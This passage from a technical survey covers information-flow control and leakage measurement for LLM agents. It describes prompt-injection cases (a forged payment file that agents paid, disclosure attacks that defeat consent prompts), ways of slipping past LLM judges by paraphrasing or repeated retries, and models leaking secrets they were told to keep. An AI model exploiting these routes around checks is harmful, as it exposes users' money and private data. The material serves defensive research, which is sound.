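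A program can also compute the target label. If it chose "trusted" or "untrusted" according to the balance, the trust label would reveal something about the balance. The rule prevents this by evaluating the value under a program-counter label that includes the label of the choice, so the result becomes secret.

Endorsement is meant to let untrusted data affect trusted results, so it necessarily breaks noninterference for trust. Garby and colleagues prove that it still preserves secrecy. Their theorem, insulated noninterference, applies the main LLMbda guarantee to an observer who sees all public data, trusted or not. If only the secrets change, this observer sees compatible results, whatever text the attacker supplies and however the program relabels trust.

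The proof requires only that labels split into two independent parts. Swapping the parts turns `endorse` into `declassify`, and the same theorem then guarantees that lowering secrecy cannot turn untrusted data into trusted data. If the part that `endorse` can change is empty, `endorse` does nothing and the theorem is ordinary noninterference. If that part is the whole label, `endorse` can change anything and the theorem guarantees nothing.

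The theorem covers relabelling in only one direction at a time. A program that can both lower secrecy and raise trust would need conditions linking the two, such as those of nonmalleable flow. LLMbda's rule does not require transparency, as the second row of the table shows. Omitting this requirement is safe as long as the value's secrecy label still controls who may receive it, but not if a tool releases secrets just because they are trusted.

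One mistaken endorsement can also permit many more. If a program endorses an email too early and then has a model write code from it, that code runs with a trusted label, so its own endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues suggest a wrapper that adds a mark to each endorsed value and stops the program if it tries to endorse a marked value again. Generated code may endorse values only through the wrapper. They have no formal definition of what the wrapper achieves, partly because two programs can return the same value with the same label even when untrusted data decided whether an endorsement happened in one but not the other.

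A definition based on what an observer learns at each endorsement would also have problems with random choices. If a program releases an encrypted value, the observer learns nothing at that moment, but releasing the key later makes the earlier release informative.

### Paying as a file instructs

Garby and colleagues measured how much endorsement helps Randori, the LLMbda agent, by removing the construct and rerunning the AgentDojo banking tasks with two of their three models.

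| | With endorsement | Without endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus, no attack | 36 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Qwen3.7-plus, under attack | 274 of 432 | 260 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5, no attack | 31 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5, under attack | 257 of 432 | 243 of 432 |

The confidence intervals overlap widely, but the difference is in the direction the label rules predict. Three of the 16 tasks, each run three times, require the agent to read a file and take a trusted action based on it, which is impossible without endorsement. Two of these tasks are hard even with endorsement, so removing it could turn fewer than nine successes into failures.

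Endorsement also explains the two attacks that succeeded against Randori. Both occurred with GPT-5.2, in two of three repetitions of the same task and attack. The user tells the agent to make the payment described in a text file, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the payment tool would reject the untrusted account number. However, the experiment without endorsement did not include GPT-5.2, and no attack succeeded against the two models it did include, with or without endorsement. The experiment therefore measured how many more tasks were completed with endorsement, but not how much endorsement weakens security.

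Garby and colleagues consider this attack outside the scope of flow control. Labels record where text came from but not whether it is genuine. The genuine bill and the forged one arrive in the same file with the same label, so any policy based on that label must allow both payments or block both, and FIDES blocks both. Costa and colleagues report that reading a file lowers the trust level of the context, which prevents most banking actions, including the scheduled payment in one banking task.

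As further evidence, Garby and colleagues say that four independent systems have the same remaining failures. But only Randori and CaMeL made payments that a document had requested. The TACIT failure, and one that Costa and colleagues discounted for FIDES, were quotations of the attacker's words, which is a different problem from paying a forged bill. The argument from labels doesn't depend on how many systems share a failure, though, because it follows from what a label is.

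How soon an agent reaches this limit depends on how detailed the labels are. If the file system recorded each file's last writer, the plumber's bill would have a different label from one that a stranger had overwritten, and a policy could accept only the plumber's. The record would not help if the plumber sent an inflated bill. Better provenance reduces the number of people who can cheat the user, but the user still has to trust the remaining ones.

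Garby and colleagues argue that a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a file has authorised it to trust that file, and that the endorsement only records this delegation. That seems right when the request names the file and the action. But a model decides what the request delegates, and nothing in Randori stops that model from endorsing more than the user meant. Attackers can't influence the decision, because the model plans before it reads outside data, but the model can still get it wrong.

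### When a model judges the release

Some systems use a language model to decide whether a particular message may be sent. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied agents that hold one person's private records and receive messages from other people. They first tested defences that put the release rules in the agent's prompt. With one prompt, which describes a step-by-step consent procedure, agents disclosed 1.9% to 3.0% of sensitive items under two older attacks and 43.8% to 75.6% under three new kinds of attack. The new attacks work without injected commands by making disclosure look like ordinary shared work, so the model does not classify it as a case where the consent procedure applies.

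FlowSeal moves the check out of the agent's conversation. Ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares data. It permits messages to recipients whom the owner of the records trusts and blocks messages to those on a list of untrusted recipients. If the recipient is in neither group and the agent has read protected records, the code queries a separate model, which receives only the relevant records and the proposed message and answers "safe" or "blocked".

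Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The best prompt-based defence completed 75.9%. To see how much depends on the checker, Shim and colleagues replaced it with fixed answers and repeated one of the new attacks:

| Checker for unknown recipients | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
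| Language model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Because of label creep, the taint check alone can't separate harmless messages from harmful ones, so the model has to. The second row shows some leaks, although a system that blocks every message to an unknown recipient should leak nothing. Either the model that scored the leaks made some mistakes, or a few disclosures got past the interceptor.

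The checker can also block too much, and the agent may not ask for permission when it should. When the owner was willing to consent, agents with FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the records they were entitled to share, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four prompt-based defences. Shim and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the agents asking for consent less often.

Their theorem guarantees that no content derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". The checker doesn't read the attacker's messages, which removes an easy way to mislead it, but it reads the proposed message, whose wording the attacker may have influenced through the agent. The release decision is therefore not robust in the sense of Zdancewic and Myers. Shim and colleagues report that the checker fails mainly by missing protected facts that the agent has paraphrased.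 They also exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so the results don't measure how FlowSeal would handle the hidden line in the invoice.

FIDES enforces its policy outside the language model. In Costa and colleagues' pseudocode, the loop around the model tests the policy before each tool call and aborts if the test fails. The model chooses which call to request, but it cannot skip the test or decide its outcome. Shim and colleagues are therefore wrong to write, when contrasting FIDES with their own design, that the model performs all of the policy enforcement. With correct labels and the permitted-reader rule, FIDES would refuse to write a protected record to a page that outsiders can read, however innocent the request looked to the model. It would also refuse many harmless messages that FlowSeal's checker allows. Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES in their comparison.

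### From a guarantee to an error rate

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, give a definition that allows for both permitted flows and chance. Let $o$ be a text the attacker chose and $o_0$ a harmless one. A function $L$ extracts whatever the policy permits the agent to use from each. The agent satisfies noninterference with permitted leakage if

$$\left|\Pr[\text{violation} \mid o] - \Pr[\text{violation} \mid o_0]\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } L(o) = L(o_0)$$

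For the plumber's invoice, $L$ might return the amount and the account number. Adding a hidden line changes neither, so the definition allows it to raise the chance of a forbidden payment by at most $\varepsilon$. Replacing the account number changes the output of $L$, so the definition sets no limit on the increase. The guarantee does not cover the forged bill, for the same reason that Randori's does not.

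Alpay and Alpay also bound the probability that an agent carries out a forbidden action. Let $q$ be the probability that the forbidden text is still visible to the model after any filtering, and let $\delta$ bound the probability that the model produces the forbidden output when the text is not visible. If a validator checks the output and misses at most a fraction $r$ of violations, the risk is at most

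$$r\,\bigl(q + (1-q)\,\delta\bigr)$$

If nothing removes the text beforehand, $q = 1$ and the bound is $r$. When correct code checks the labels, $r$ is zero for every violation the labels define, whatever the model writes. When a model acts as judge, $r$ is positive and has to be estimated.

Their experiments illustrate the difference between removing text and marking it. They ran 576 trials, half of them with attacks, on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. In one test, the context included another customer's record containing a secret code. The models repeated the code in 19% of attacked trials with no defence, and in 56% when the prompt marked the record as untrusted data. They never repeated it when software removed the code before the models ran. Each of these rates comes from only 16 trials, and the scoring counts only exact copies of the code, so the zero doesn't rule out a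 paraphrased leak. The experiments did not include a validator, so they give no estimate of $r$.

Estimating $r$ for a judge is difficult because the attacker influences which messages the judge reads. A miss rate measured on one collection of attacks may not hold for the next. The consent prompt's miss rate, for example, rose from about 3% to over 40%. Attackers can also retry. If a judge independently misses 3% of violations, an attacker who makes 23 attempts has a better than even chance of getting at least one past it.

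Running the judge at temperature zero would not restore the guarantee. Even if its answers were repeatable, it would still be wrong about some messages, and an attacker who found such a message could use it every time.

The judge's answer can also leak information, because it depends on the protected records. A person who notices which messages arrive and which the judge blocks can learn something about the records from each decision, much as someone trying PINs at a cash machine learns from each one it accepts or rejects.

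## Measuring leakage in bits

A cash machine that checks a PIN and a program that prints the PIN both violate noninterference, but the second leaks far more. Quantitative information flow measures how much a program leaks, so a designer can accept a small leak and reject a large one. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, treats noninterference as the special case in which the leakage is zero.

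A measure of leakage has to correspond to some actual danger. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) says that if a theory finds a leak of $x$ bits, then $x$ should help to bound what an attacker can do. Researchers have proposed several measures, and some of them rank the same two programs in opposite orders.

### Channels, priors and posteriors

Suppose the assistant's mailbox contains a flight booking that shows whether the user is away this week. A stranger writes to ask when to deliver a parcel. The model replies either "a" (next week would be better) or "b" (any day this week is fine). It samples "a" with probability 0.9 if the user is away and 0.2 if the user is at home.

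These probabilities make up the channel, a table with a row for each secret and a column for each output:

| | "a" | "b" |
|---|---|---|
| Away | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| At home | 0.2 | 0.8 |

We write $C(x,y)$ for the entry in row $x$ and column $y$. Each row sums to 1. For a deterministic program, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The table describes the channel for one question from the stranger and one state of the rest of the mailbox, and a different question would give a different channel.

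The prior, $\pi$, is what the observer believes about the secret before seeing the output. Let the stranger start with even odds that the user is away. The posterior is the belief after seeing output $y$, and Bayes' theorem gives it as

$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{\pi(x)\,C(x,y)}{P(y)}$$

| | "a" | "b" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this reply with the user away | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Probability of this reply with the user at home | 0.10 | 0.40 |
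| Probability of this reply | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Posterior probability that the user is away | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the channel and has unlimited time to compute. Real attackers usually have neither advantage, so the measures tend to overestimate how much they can learn.

### Mutual information and Smith's objection

The older measures start from Shannon entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

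$$H(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(x)}$$

Mutual information is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors. In the parcel example, the stranger starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Of this, 0.68 bits remain after "a" and 0.50 bits after "b". The average is 0.60 bits, so the mutual information is 0.40 bits.

By 2009 most researchers in the field had settled on this measure. Smith objected that it can be small even when the attacker has a good chance of guessing the whole secret. His argument compares two programs, here with a random 64-bit key as the secret. One of them prints the key if it is a multiple of 8:

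```
if key mod 8 = 0 then output := key
else output := 1
```

The other always prints the last nine bits of the key.

| | Prints multiples of 8 | Prints the last nine bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Uncertainty that remains | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in $2^{55}$ |
| Average number of guesses to find the key | about $7 \times 10^{18}$ | about $2 \times 10^{16}$ |

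One program reveals the entire key in one run out of eight, while the nine-bit program leaves the attacker with one chance in 36 quadrillion of guessing the key. Yet mutual information rates the nine-bit program as slightly worse. The average number of guesses is also misleading. It makes the program that prints whole keys look several hundred times safer, because the seven runs in eight that reveal almost nothing dominate the average.

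Fano's inequality converts the remaining uncertainty into a minimum chance that a single guess fails. For the program that prints multiples of 8, this minimum is about 86%, close to the true chance of 87.5%. For the nine-bit program it is 84%, although a guess is practically certain to fail. In general, a bound based only on the remaining uncertainty can't be much better, because that uncertainty is nearly the same for both programs.

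Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, explains why mutual information fails here. It suits an engineer who sends a long series of messages through a channel and cares about the average rate, but an attacker often sees only one output or a few.

### Vulnerability and min-entropy leakage

Smith therefore starts from the attack itself. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability that an attacker guesses it correctly in one try. Before any output, the best guess is the most probable secret, so

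$$V(\pi) = \max_x \pi(x)$$

After seeing an output, the attacker picks the most probable secret given that output. Averaging over the outputs gives the posterior vulnerability:

$$V(\pi, C) = \sum_y \max_x \pi(x)\,C(x,y)$$

In the parcel example, the stranger guesses "away" after "a" and "at home" after "b". These guesses are right with probability $0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85$, up from 0.5. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the chance of success rises:

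$$\log_2 \frac{V(\pi,C)}{V(\pi)} = \log_2 \frac{0.85}{0.5} = \log_2 1.7 \approx 0.77 \text{ bits}$$

This is nearly twice the mutual information of 0.40 bits for the same channel and prior. A reported leakage of "0.4 bits" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

Min-entropy leakage ranks Smith's two programs as one would want. The program that prints the key only when it is a multiple of 8 leaks about 61 of the key's 64 bits, and the program that prints nine bits of the key leaks 9.

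Vulnerability is defined for a single guess, but it also bounds the success of an attacker with $m$ guesses, whose probability of success is at most $m$ times the vulnerability. If a thousand guesses give a serious chance of success, one guess has at least a thousandth of that chance.

The PIN check leaks 1 bit by this measure. If all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, the answer to one attempt doubles the chance of guessing the PIN correctly afterwards, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The mutual information is only about 0.0015 bits. Smith notes a weakness in the measure. Asking whether the PIN is below 5,000 also leaks 1 bit, but repeating that kind of question finds any PIN within 14 steps, while repeating the check can take thousands.

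### Min-capacity

Leakage depends on the prior, and a designer seldom knows what the attacker already believes. Min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors. It has a simple formula, which Mestel credits to Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi:

$$\text{min-capacity}(C) = \log_2 \sum_y \max_x C(x,y)$$

Min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of each column's largest entry. For the parcel channel, the sum is $0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7$, so the min-capacity is 0.77 bits. This equals the leakage computed above because a uniform prior always reaches the maximum leakage.

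In a deterministic program, every entry is 0 or 1, and each output that can occur has a 1 somewhere in its column, so the sum of the column maxima is the number of distinct outputs. The capacity is the logarithm of that number. If the model always answered "a" for an absent user and "b" for one at home, the capacity would be $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Sampling cannot raise this figure, because no entry exceeds 1. A model that must choose between two replies therefore leaks at most 1 bit per reply, whatever its weights.

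Shannon capacity, the largest mutual information over all priors, gives the same number for deterministic programs. Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, illustrate how far capacity can be from the mutual information for one prior. Checking a guess against a random 64-bit password leaks about $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ bits. If the attacker's guess has a 50% chance of being right, the same check leaks one bit.

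For ordinary code, a tool can check the number of outputs without running the code on every input. Heusser and Malacaria wrote a small test program that calls a function on three unknown secrets, assumes that the first two outputs differ, and asserts that the third equals one of them. A model checker then searches systematically for secrets that break the assertion. If it finds any, the function has at least three outputs and leaks more than 1 bit. With larger versions of this test, they showed that known flaws in the Linux kernel leaked at least 6 or 7 bits, and for three of the four flaws they proved that the official patch stopped the leak. The method needs code that the checker can translate into logic. For a language model behind a network connection, one has to estimate the channel from samples instead.

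### Gain functions

Smith gives a third program, which prints all of the key except its last three bits. It leaks 61 bits, almost exactly as much as the program that prints only keys that are multiples of 8. The third program always lets the attacker narrow the key down to eight candidates, while the other reveals the whole key one time in eight, and the attacker knows when that has happened. Printing most of the bits is worse if the attacker can try several keys, but printing the whole key occasionally may be worse if a wrong key sets off an alarm, because the attacker can wait for a run that reveals it.

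A gain function describes what the attacker is after. It assigns a value $g(w,x)$ to taking action $w$ when the secret is $x$. The vulnerability then becomes the best expected gain, before and after seeing the output:

$$V_g(\pi) = \max_w \sum_x \pi(x)\,g(w,x), \qquad V_g(\pi,C) = \sum_y \max_w \sum_x C(x,y)\,\pi(x)\,g(w,x)$$

The $g$-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the adversary's best expected gain after seeing the output to the best expected gain before seeing it. If the actions are guesses, with gain 1 for the exact secret and 0 otherwise, $g$-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

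An approximate guess may be enough for an attacker. Suppose the balance is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9,999 and the assistant reveals how many full hundreds it contains. The chance of guessing the exact balance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. But a fraudster choosing how large an invoice to forge might only need to know the balance to within 50, and the chance of guessing that closely rises from about 1% to 100%.

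The attacker may also care mostly about a rare case. If the user in the parcel channel is away only 10% of the time, the best guess without a reply is "at home", which is right 90% of the time. After the reply "a", the probability that the user is away rises to one third, but "at home" is still the better guess. The guess never changes, so the prior and posterior vulnerabilities are both 0.9 and the min-entropy leakage is zero.

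A burglar would still find the reply useful. Suppose breaking into an empty house is worth 1, breaking in with the user at home is worth 0, and going elsewhere is worth a safe 0.2. Without the reply, the burglar expects 0.1 from breaking in and goes elsewhere. After "a", breaking in is worth one third on average, so the burglar breaks in. The user therefore faces a break-in after 27% of such enquiries instead of none, and the burglar's expected gain rises from 0.2 to 0.236, a $g$-leakage of 0.24 bits.

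### A bound for every attacker

A designer can't list everything a stranger might want from a mailbox, but doesn't need such a list to bound the leakage. By the miracle theorem, the $g$-leakage is at most the min-capacity for every prior and every non-negative gain function.

The proof is short. In the formula for $V_g(\pi,C)$, replace each entry $C(x,y)$ with the largest entry in its column. This can't lower the result, because the gains are not negative. The column maximum no longer depends on $x$, so it comes out of the inner sum:

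$$V_g(\pi,C) \;\le\; \sum_y \Bigl(\max_{x'} C(x',y)\Bigr) \max_w \sum_x \pi(x)\,g(w,x) \;=\; \Bigl(\sum_y \max_{x'} C(x',y)\Bigr)\, V_g(\pi)$$

The reply about the parcel can therefore multiply any attacker's expected gain by at most 1.7, and it multiplies the burglar's by 1.18. In the balance example, the bound is the sum of the column maxima, which is 100, and the fraudster's chance of success rises by a factor of 99. No smaller bound would hold for every attacker, because an attacker who has a uniform prior and tries to guess the exact secret reaches this one.

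The bound also covers secrets that the program never handles. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a user who must replace a one-letter password, chosen from A, B and C, with a different one. An onlooker then learns one letter that the new password is not. That letter is the old password half the time, so the onlooker's chance of guessing the old password rises from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. If the user still has the old password on another site, that site is now at more risk. The increase, a factor of 1.5, is exactly the sum of the column maxima for the channel from the new password to the letter the onlooker learns.

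Mestel states that this protection requires the output to depend on the other secret only through the channel's input. A language model's context can easily violate this condition. If the channel has rows only for "away" and "at home", but the model also reads the user's medical letters before replying, the figure of 1.7 does not limit what the reply reveals about those letters. The rows would have to cover everything secret in the context.

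How much a bound on a ratio matters also depends on the starting value. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) consider a program that reveals one password from a list of 1,000 users' random 10-bit passwords. An attacker who wants the entire list improves their chance of guessing it from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$, while one who wants any single password goes from a chance of $2^{-10}$ to certainty. Both leaks are 10 bits, but only the second matters in practice. They therefore also study additive leakage, the posterior vulnerability minus the prior one, which is negligible for the entire list and about 0.999 for a single password.

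Differences are also the natural measure when gains are in money, because an attacker can compare them with the cost of the attack. Unlike the ratio, they allow losses. Suppose we score the burglar's options as 0 for going elsewhere, 1 for an empty house and −0.25 for an occupied one. The burglar makes the same choices as before, but the expected gain now goes from 0 to 0.045, so the ratio is infinite while the additive leakage is only 0.045. The theorem excludes this scoring because one of the gains is negative.

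### The worst single output

All the measures so far average over outputs. Suppose a model gives a neutral reply 99 times in 100 and otherwise states whether the user is away. The column maxima are 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, so the min-capacity is $\log_2 1.01$, or about 0.014 bits. That is reassuring if one stranger asks one question, but an attacker who writes to a thousand users can expect about ten definite answers and will know which ones they are.

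A max-case measure is determined by the most revealing output instead. Observing output $y$ multiplies the probability of secret $x$ by $C(x,y)/P(y)$. This factor is largest when the observer was already almost certain of the secret that makes $y$ least likely, because $P(y)$ is then close to the smallest entry in the column for $y$. Over all priors and outputs, the upper limit of this factor is the largest ratio between two entries in the same column.

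This ratio is also what local differential privacy restricts. Local differential privacy is a standard for collecting data from people who randomise their answers before sending them. A mechanism satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every output $y$ and every two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$P(y \mid x) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(y \mid x')$$

Ordinary differential privacy requires this only for databases that differ in one person's data. Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Epsilon*, treat these mechanisms as channels. In their account, the max-case capacity equals $e^\varepsilon$ for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that the channel satisfies. This capacity bounds both average-case and max-case leakage for every prior and gain function.

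In the parcel channel, the ratios are $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ for "a" and $0.8/0.1 = 8$ for "b". The max-case capacity is therefore 8, or 3 bits, and $\varepsilon = \ln 8 \approx 2.08$. A reply can leak 3 bits about a 1-bit secret because this capacity measures the most a reply can multiply an observer's probability for a secret value. For example, an observer who gave the user only a 0.1% chance of being at home would raise this to about 0.8% after "b", nearly eight times as much, but would still think the user was probably away.

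The same thing happens with the earlier model that prints a four-digit balance with probability 0.99 and otherwise draws a number at random. This is an instance of generalized randomized response, one of the seven mechanisms that Gonze and colleagues analyse. For $k$ possible secrets, it reports the true one with probability $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+k-1)$, and the column maxima sum to $pk$. With $k = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.990001$, the min-capacity is 13.27 bits, almost all of the secret's 13.29 bits, and the max-case capacity is 990,001, or 19.9 bits.

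Average and worst-case measures can rank channels in opposite orders. The model that occasionally outputs the secret has a far lower min-capacity than the parcel channel, 0.014 bits against 0.77. But its max-case capacity is infinite, because the output "the user is away" has probability zero when the user is at home. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) found more generally that Shannon and min-entropy capacity can both approach zero while $\varepsilon$ goes to infinity.

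The max-case measure is nearly useless for deterministic programs, because any program whose output depends on the secret has a column with both a 1 and a 0, which makes its $\varepsilon$ infinite. The PIN check and the program that prints the PIN therefore get the same score. Smith criticizes an earlier worst-case measure for a similar reason. That measure is the smallest expected number of guesses after any output, which is 1 for both programs.

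A sampled model normally has a finite $\varepsilon$, since it gives every token some probability, but $\varepsilon$ may be very large for long replies. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the ratios multiply. If the secret changes each token's probability by a factor of at most 1.1, the ratio for a 100-token reply can reach $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. Therefore, $\varepsilon$ is small for whole replies only if the secret has almost no effect on any token's probability.

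The measures disagree, but one comparison holds for all average-case attackers at once. A channel $A$ refines a channel $B$ if $A$ is equivalent to running $B$ and then processing its output without looking at the secret. Alvim and colleagues recall a theorem that $A$ refines $B$ exactly when $A$ never leaks more than $B$, whatever the prior and gain function. Suppose software swaps the model's reply about the parcel one time in ten. The probabilities of "a" become 0.82 and 0.26, the sum of the column maxima falls from 1.7 to 1.56, and the largest ratio falls from 8 to about 4.1. No attacker gains from the swap. Using this comparison, Gonze and colleagues found that some mechanisms that the privacy literature considers optimal are strictly worse than others against every attacker, or can't be ranked against them at all.

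Refinement compares channels before anyone has seen an output. A particular output can make an attacker's best guess less likely to be right. When the user is away 10% of the time, the stranger is 90% sure of "at home" before the reply and only 67% sure after "a". Subtracting the old confidence from the new would give a negative leak, although the stranger has learned something. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) proposes a measure for single outputs and proves that the measure is finite and never negative when used to compare an output with a processed version of that output.

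### What a leakage of zero means

Gray's condition for probabilistic noninterference requires all the rows of the channel to be identical. Some of the measures are zero only when this condition holds, and others can be zero for a channel that leaks. The table gives their values for the parcel channel under both priors.

| Measure | Away 50% of the time | Away 10% of the time | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
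| Mutual information | 0.40 bits | 0.14 bits | Only if the rows are identical |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.77 bits | 0 | If one guess stays best after every output |
| The burglar's $g$-leakage | 0.11 bits | 0.24 bits | If one action stays best after every output |
| Min-capacity | 0.77 bits | 0.77 bits | Only if the rows are identical |
| Max-case capacity | 3 bits | 3 bits | Only if the rows are identical |

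(The entry for mutual information assumes that the prior gives every secret some probability.)

Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when the output depends on the secret, as the second column shows. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) state otherwise in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*. Their statement holds for a uniform prior, because the leakage then equals the min-capacity. Finding no min-entropy leakage under a lopsided prior is therefore not evidence of noninterference, and most secrets worth protecting in a mailbox have lopsided priors.

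The min-capacity also measures how far a channel is from noninterference. With two secrets, the column maxima add up to 1 plus the statistical distance between the rows. The rows of the parcel channel are 0.7 apart, so its column maxima add up to 1.7. The model that answers "yes" with probability 0.500 for one balance and 0.501 for another has a min-capacity of about 0.0014 bits.

The quick test for TIPNI uses the same sum but leaves out runs that end without an answer. For two secrets, TIPNI therefore means zero min-capacity for an observer who cannot tell when a run has failed. Adding a column for failed runs lets us measure the leak through termination. For example, the program that prints its coin flip only if it matches the secret bit passes the TIPNI test. But an observer who notices when nothing is printed has a third output, which has probability 0.5 under either secret, so the column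 maxima add up to 1.5 and the min-capacity is 0.58 bits. That observer's chance of guessing the bit rises from 50% to 75%.

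## The leakage of a model that can only be sampled

All the leakage formulas require the channel table. The table in the parcel example was small because the model could give only two replies, but a model that writes free text can give far more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible 100-token replies, and the table needs a column for each, as well as a row for every secret the context might contain.

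Anyone with the model's weights can compute a single entry of the table by multiplying token probabilities, but can't compute the whole table. Customers of a commercial model often can't compute even one entry, because they see only sampled text.

### The bound from output length

One upper bound needs no table, because the min-capacity is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. For replies of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $v$ tokens,

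$$\text{min-capacity} \le n \log_2 v$$

With 100,000 possible tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits. A single token could therefore reveal a four-digit balance (13.3 bits), and eight tokens, which can carry 133 bits, could reveal a 128-bit encryption key. This upper bound holds for every model, prompt and prior, but it rules out almost no leaks when replies are longer than a few words. It is useful only when software restricts the model to a short list of outputs.

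### Counting sampled replies

An analyst can instead estimate the leakage from trial runs. In *A Tool for Estimating Information Leakage*, Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic present leakiEst, which does this for any system that can be run repeatedly. The analyst runs the system on a range of secrets and records the outputs. The tool then estimates the leakage, gives a confidence interval, and tests whether the data are evidence of a leak.

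For the parcel question, an analyst could set up a test mailbox with a flight booking, ask the question 1,000 times, remove the booking and ask another 1,000 times. Suppose the model can answer only "a" or "b", and it answers "a" 90% of the time in the first set and 20% in the second. The sum of the column maxima is then between about 1.67 and 1.73 with 95% confidence, so the min-capacity is between 0.74 and 0.79 bits. This interval bounds the leakage from above and below, but only for this question and these two mailboxes.

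The method fails on free text. If all 2,000 replies are different, each column of the estimated table has a single nonzero entry of 0.001, and the column maxima add up to 2. The estimate is therefore a full 1 bit, even for a model that ignores the booking.

Testing the table on fresh replies causes the opposite error. These replies don't appear in the table, so the attacker can only guess the more probable secret, and the estimated leakage is zero even if the model reveals the secret every time in new words. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) identifies this as the basic weakness of counting, and notes that LeakWatch, a related tool for Java programs, needs many more examples than the number of secrets multiplied by the number of outputs.

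An analyst can make counting work again by sorting the texts into a few categories, such as "suggests next week" and "accepts any day". Sorting uses only the texts, not the secret, so the categories can't leak more than the texts do, but they can leak much less. For example, if the model opens with "Hi" when the user is away and "Hello" otherwise, categories based on delivery dates discard that difference. Low leakage through the categories is therefore not evidence that the texts leak little.

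### Learning to guess the secret

Cherubin and colleagues instead use machine learning to estimate the Bayes risk, which is the error rate of the best possible attacker, or 1 minus the posterior vulnerability. They train a program on pairs of outputs and secrets, then use it to guess the secrets behind new outputs. Unlike a table of counts, the program can guess the secret behind an output that was not in its training data, for example by finding the most similar recorded output and guessing the same secret.

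The nearest-neighbour method needs far fewer examples than counting when similar outputs tend to come from the same secret. In one simulation with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, it needed 333 examples, while counting needed 35,016. In another, with a randomly generated table, both needed 10,070. For text, the result also depends on how one measures similarity.

The error of some learning methods, including nearest-neighbour ones, provably approaches the Bayes risk as the number of examples grows. But Cherubin and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee its accuracy for every system after a fixed number of examples. Their tool therefore runs several estimators and keeps the one that converges fastest.

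A finite test gives a reliable lower bound on the best attacker's success rate. If a trained guesser guesses correctly on 850 of 1,000 fresh replies, its true success rate is between about 83% and 87% with 95% confidence, and the best attacker does at least as well. The test gives no upper bound, because someone may build a better guesser. If the guesser does no better than chance, we can firmly conclude only that this guesser failed.

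### Decoders for commercial models

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to eight commercial models. They put a random number in each model's context with an instruction never to reveal it, and gave the model harmless tasks that did not ask for the number. For each model and number length, they collected ten replies per prompt for each of 1,000 numbers. They trained small language models to guess the number from the replies, and tested these decoders on a held-out tenth of the data.

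All eight models refused direct requests for the number, but the best decoders recovered every two-digit test number from the replies of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude's replies and 44% from Gemini's. An 82% success rate is 8,200 times the initial 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly, so the min-entropy leakage is about 13.0 of a possible 13.3 bits. These are the best results over many prompts and decoders, so selection may have raised them somewhat.

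The same experiment shows how far measured leakage can fall below the true leakage. For two-digit numbers, Fairoze and colleagues also used the decoders' probabilities to compute the remaining uncertainty. For Opus, 2.06 of the initial 6.64 bits remained even though the best decoder identified every test number correctly, so the decoders were evidently underconfident.

The decoders never did better than chance on GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast at four digits or more. This is encouraging, but it doesn't set an upper bound on what those models leak.

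A reader who looks for the secret in the text is a much weaker attacker than a trained classifier. In a second experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus some of a user's stored memories, such as health conditions, and had it perform routine writing tasks. Another language model searched the results for each memory. It detected 8.2% of the memories that were in the context and wrongly reported 2.4% of those that were not. At the same false-alarm rate, a trained classifier detected 14.0%. All the memories came from one user profile, so the figures may not apply to other people.

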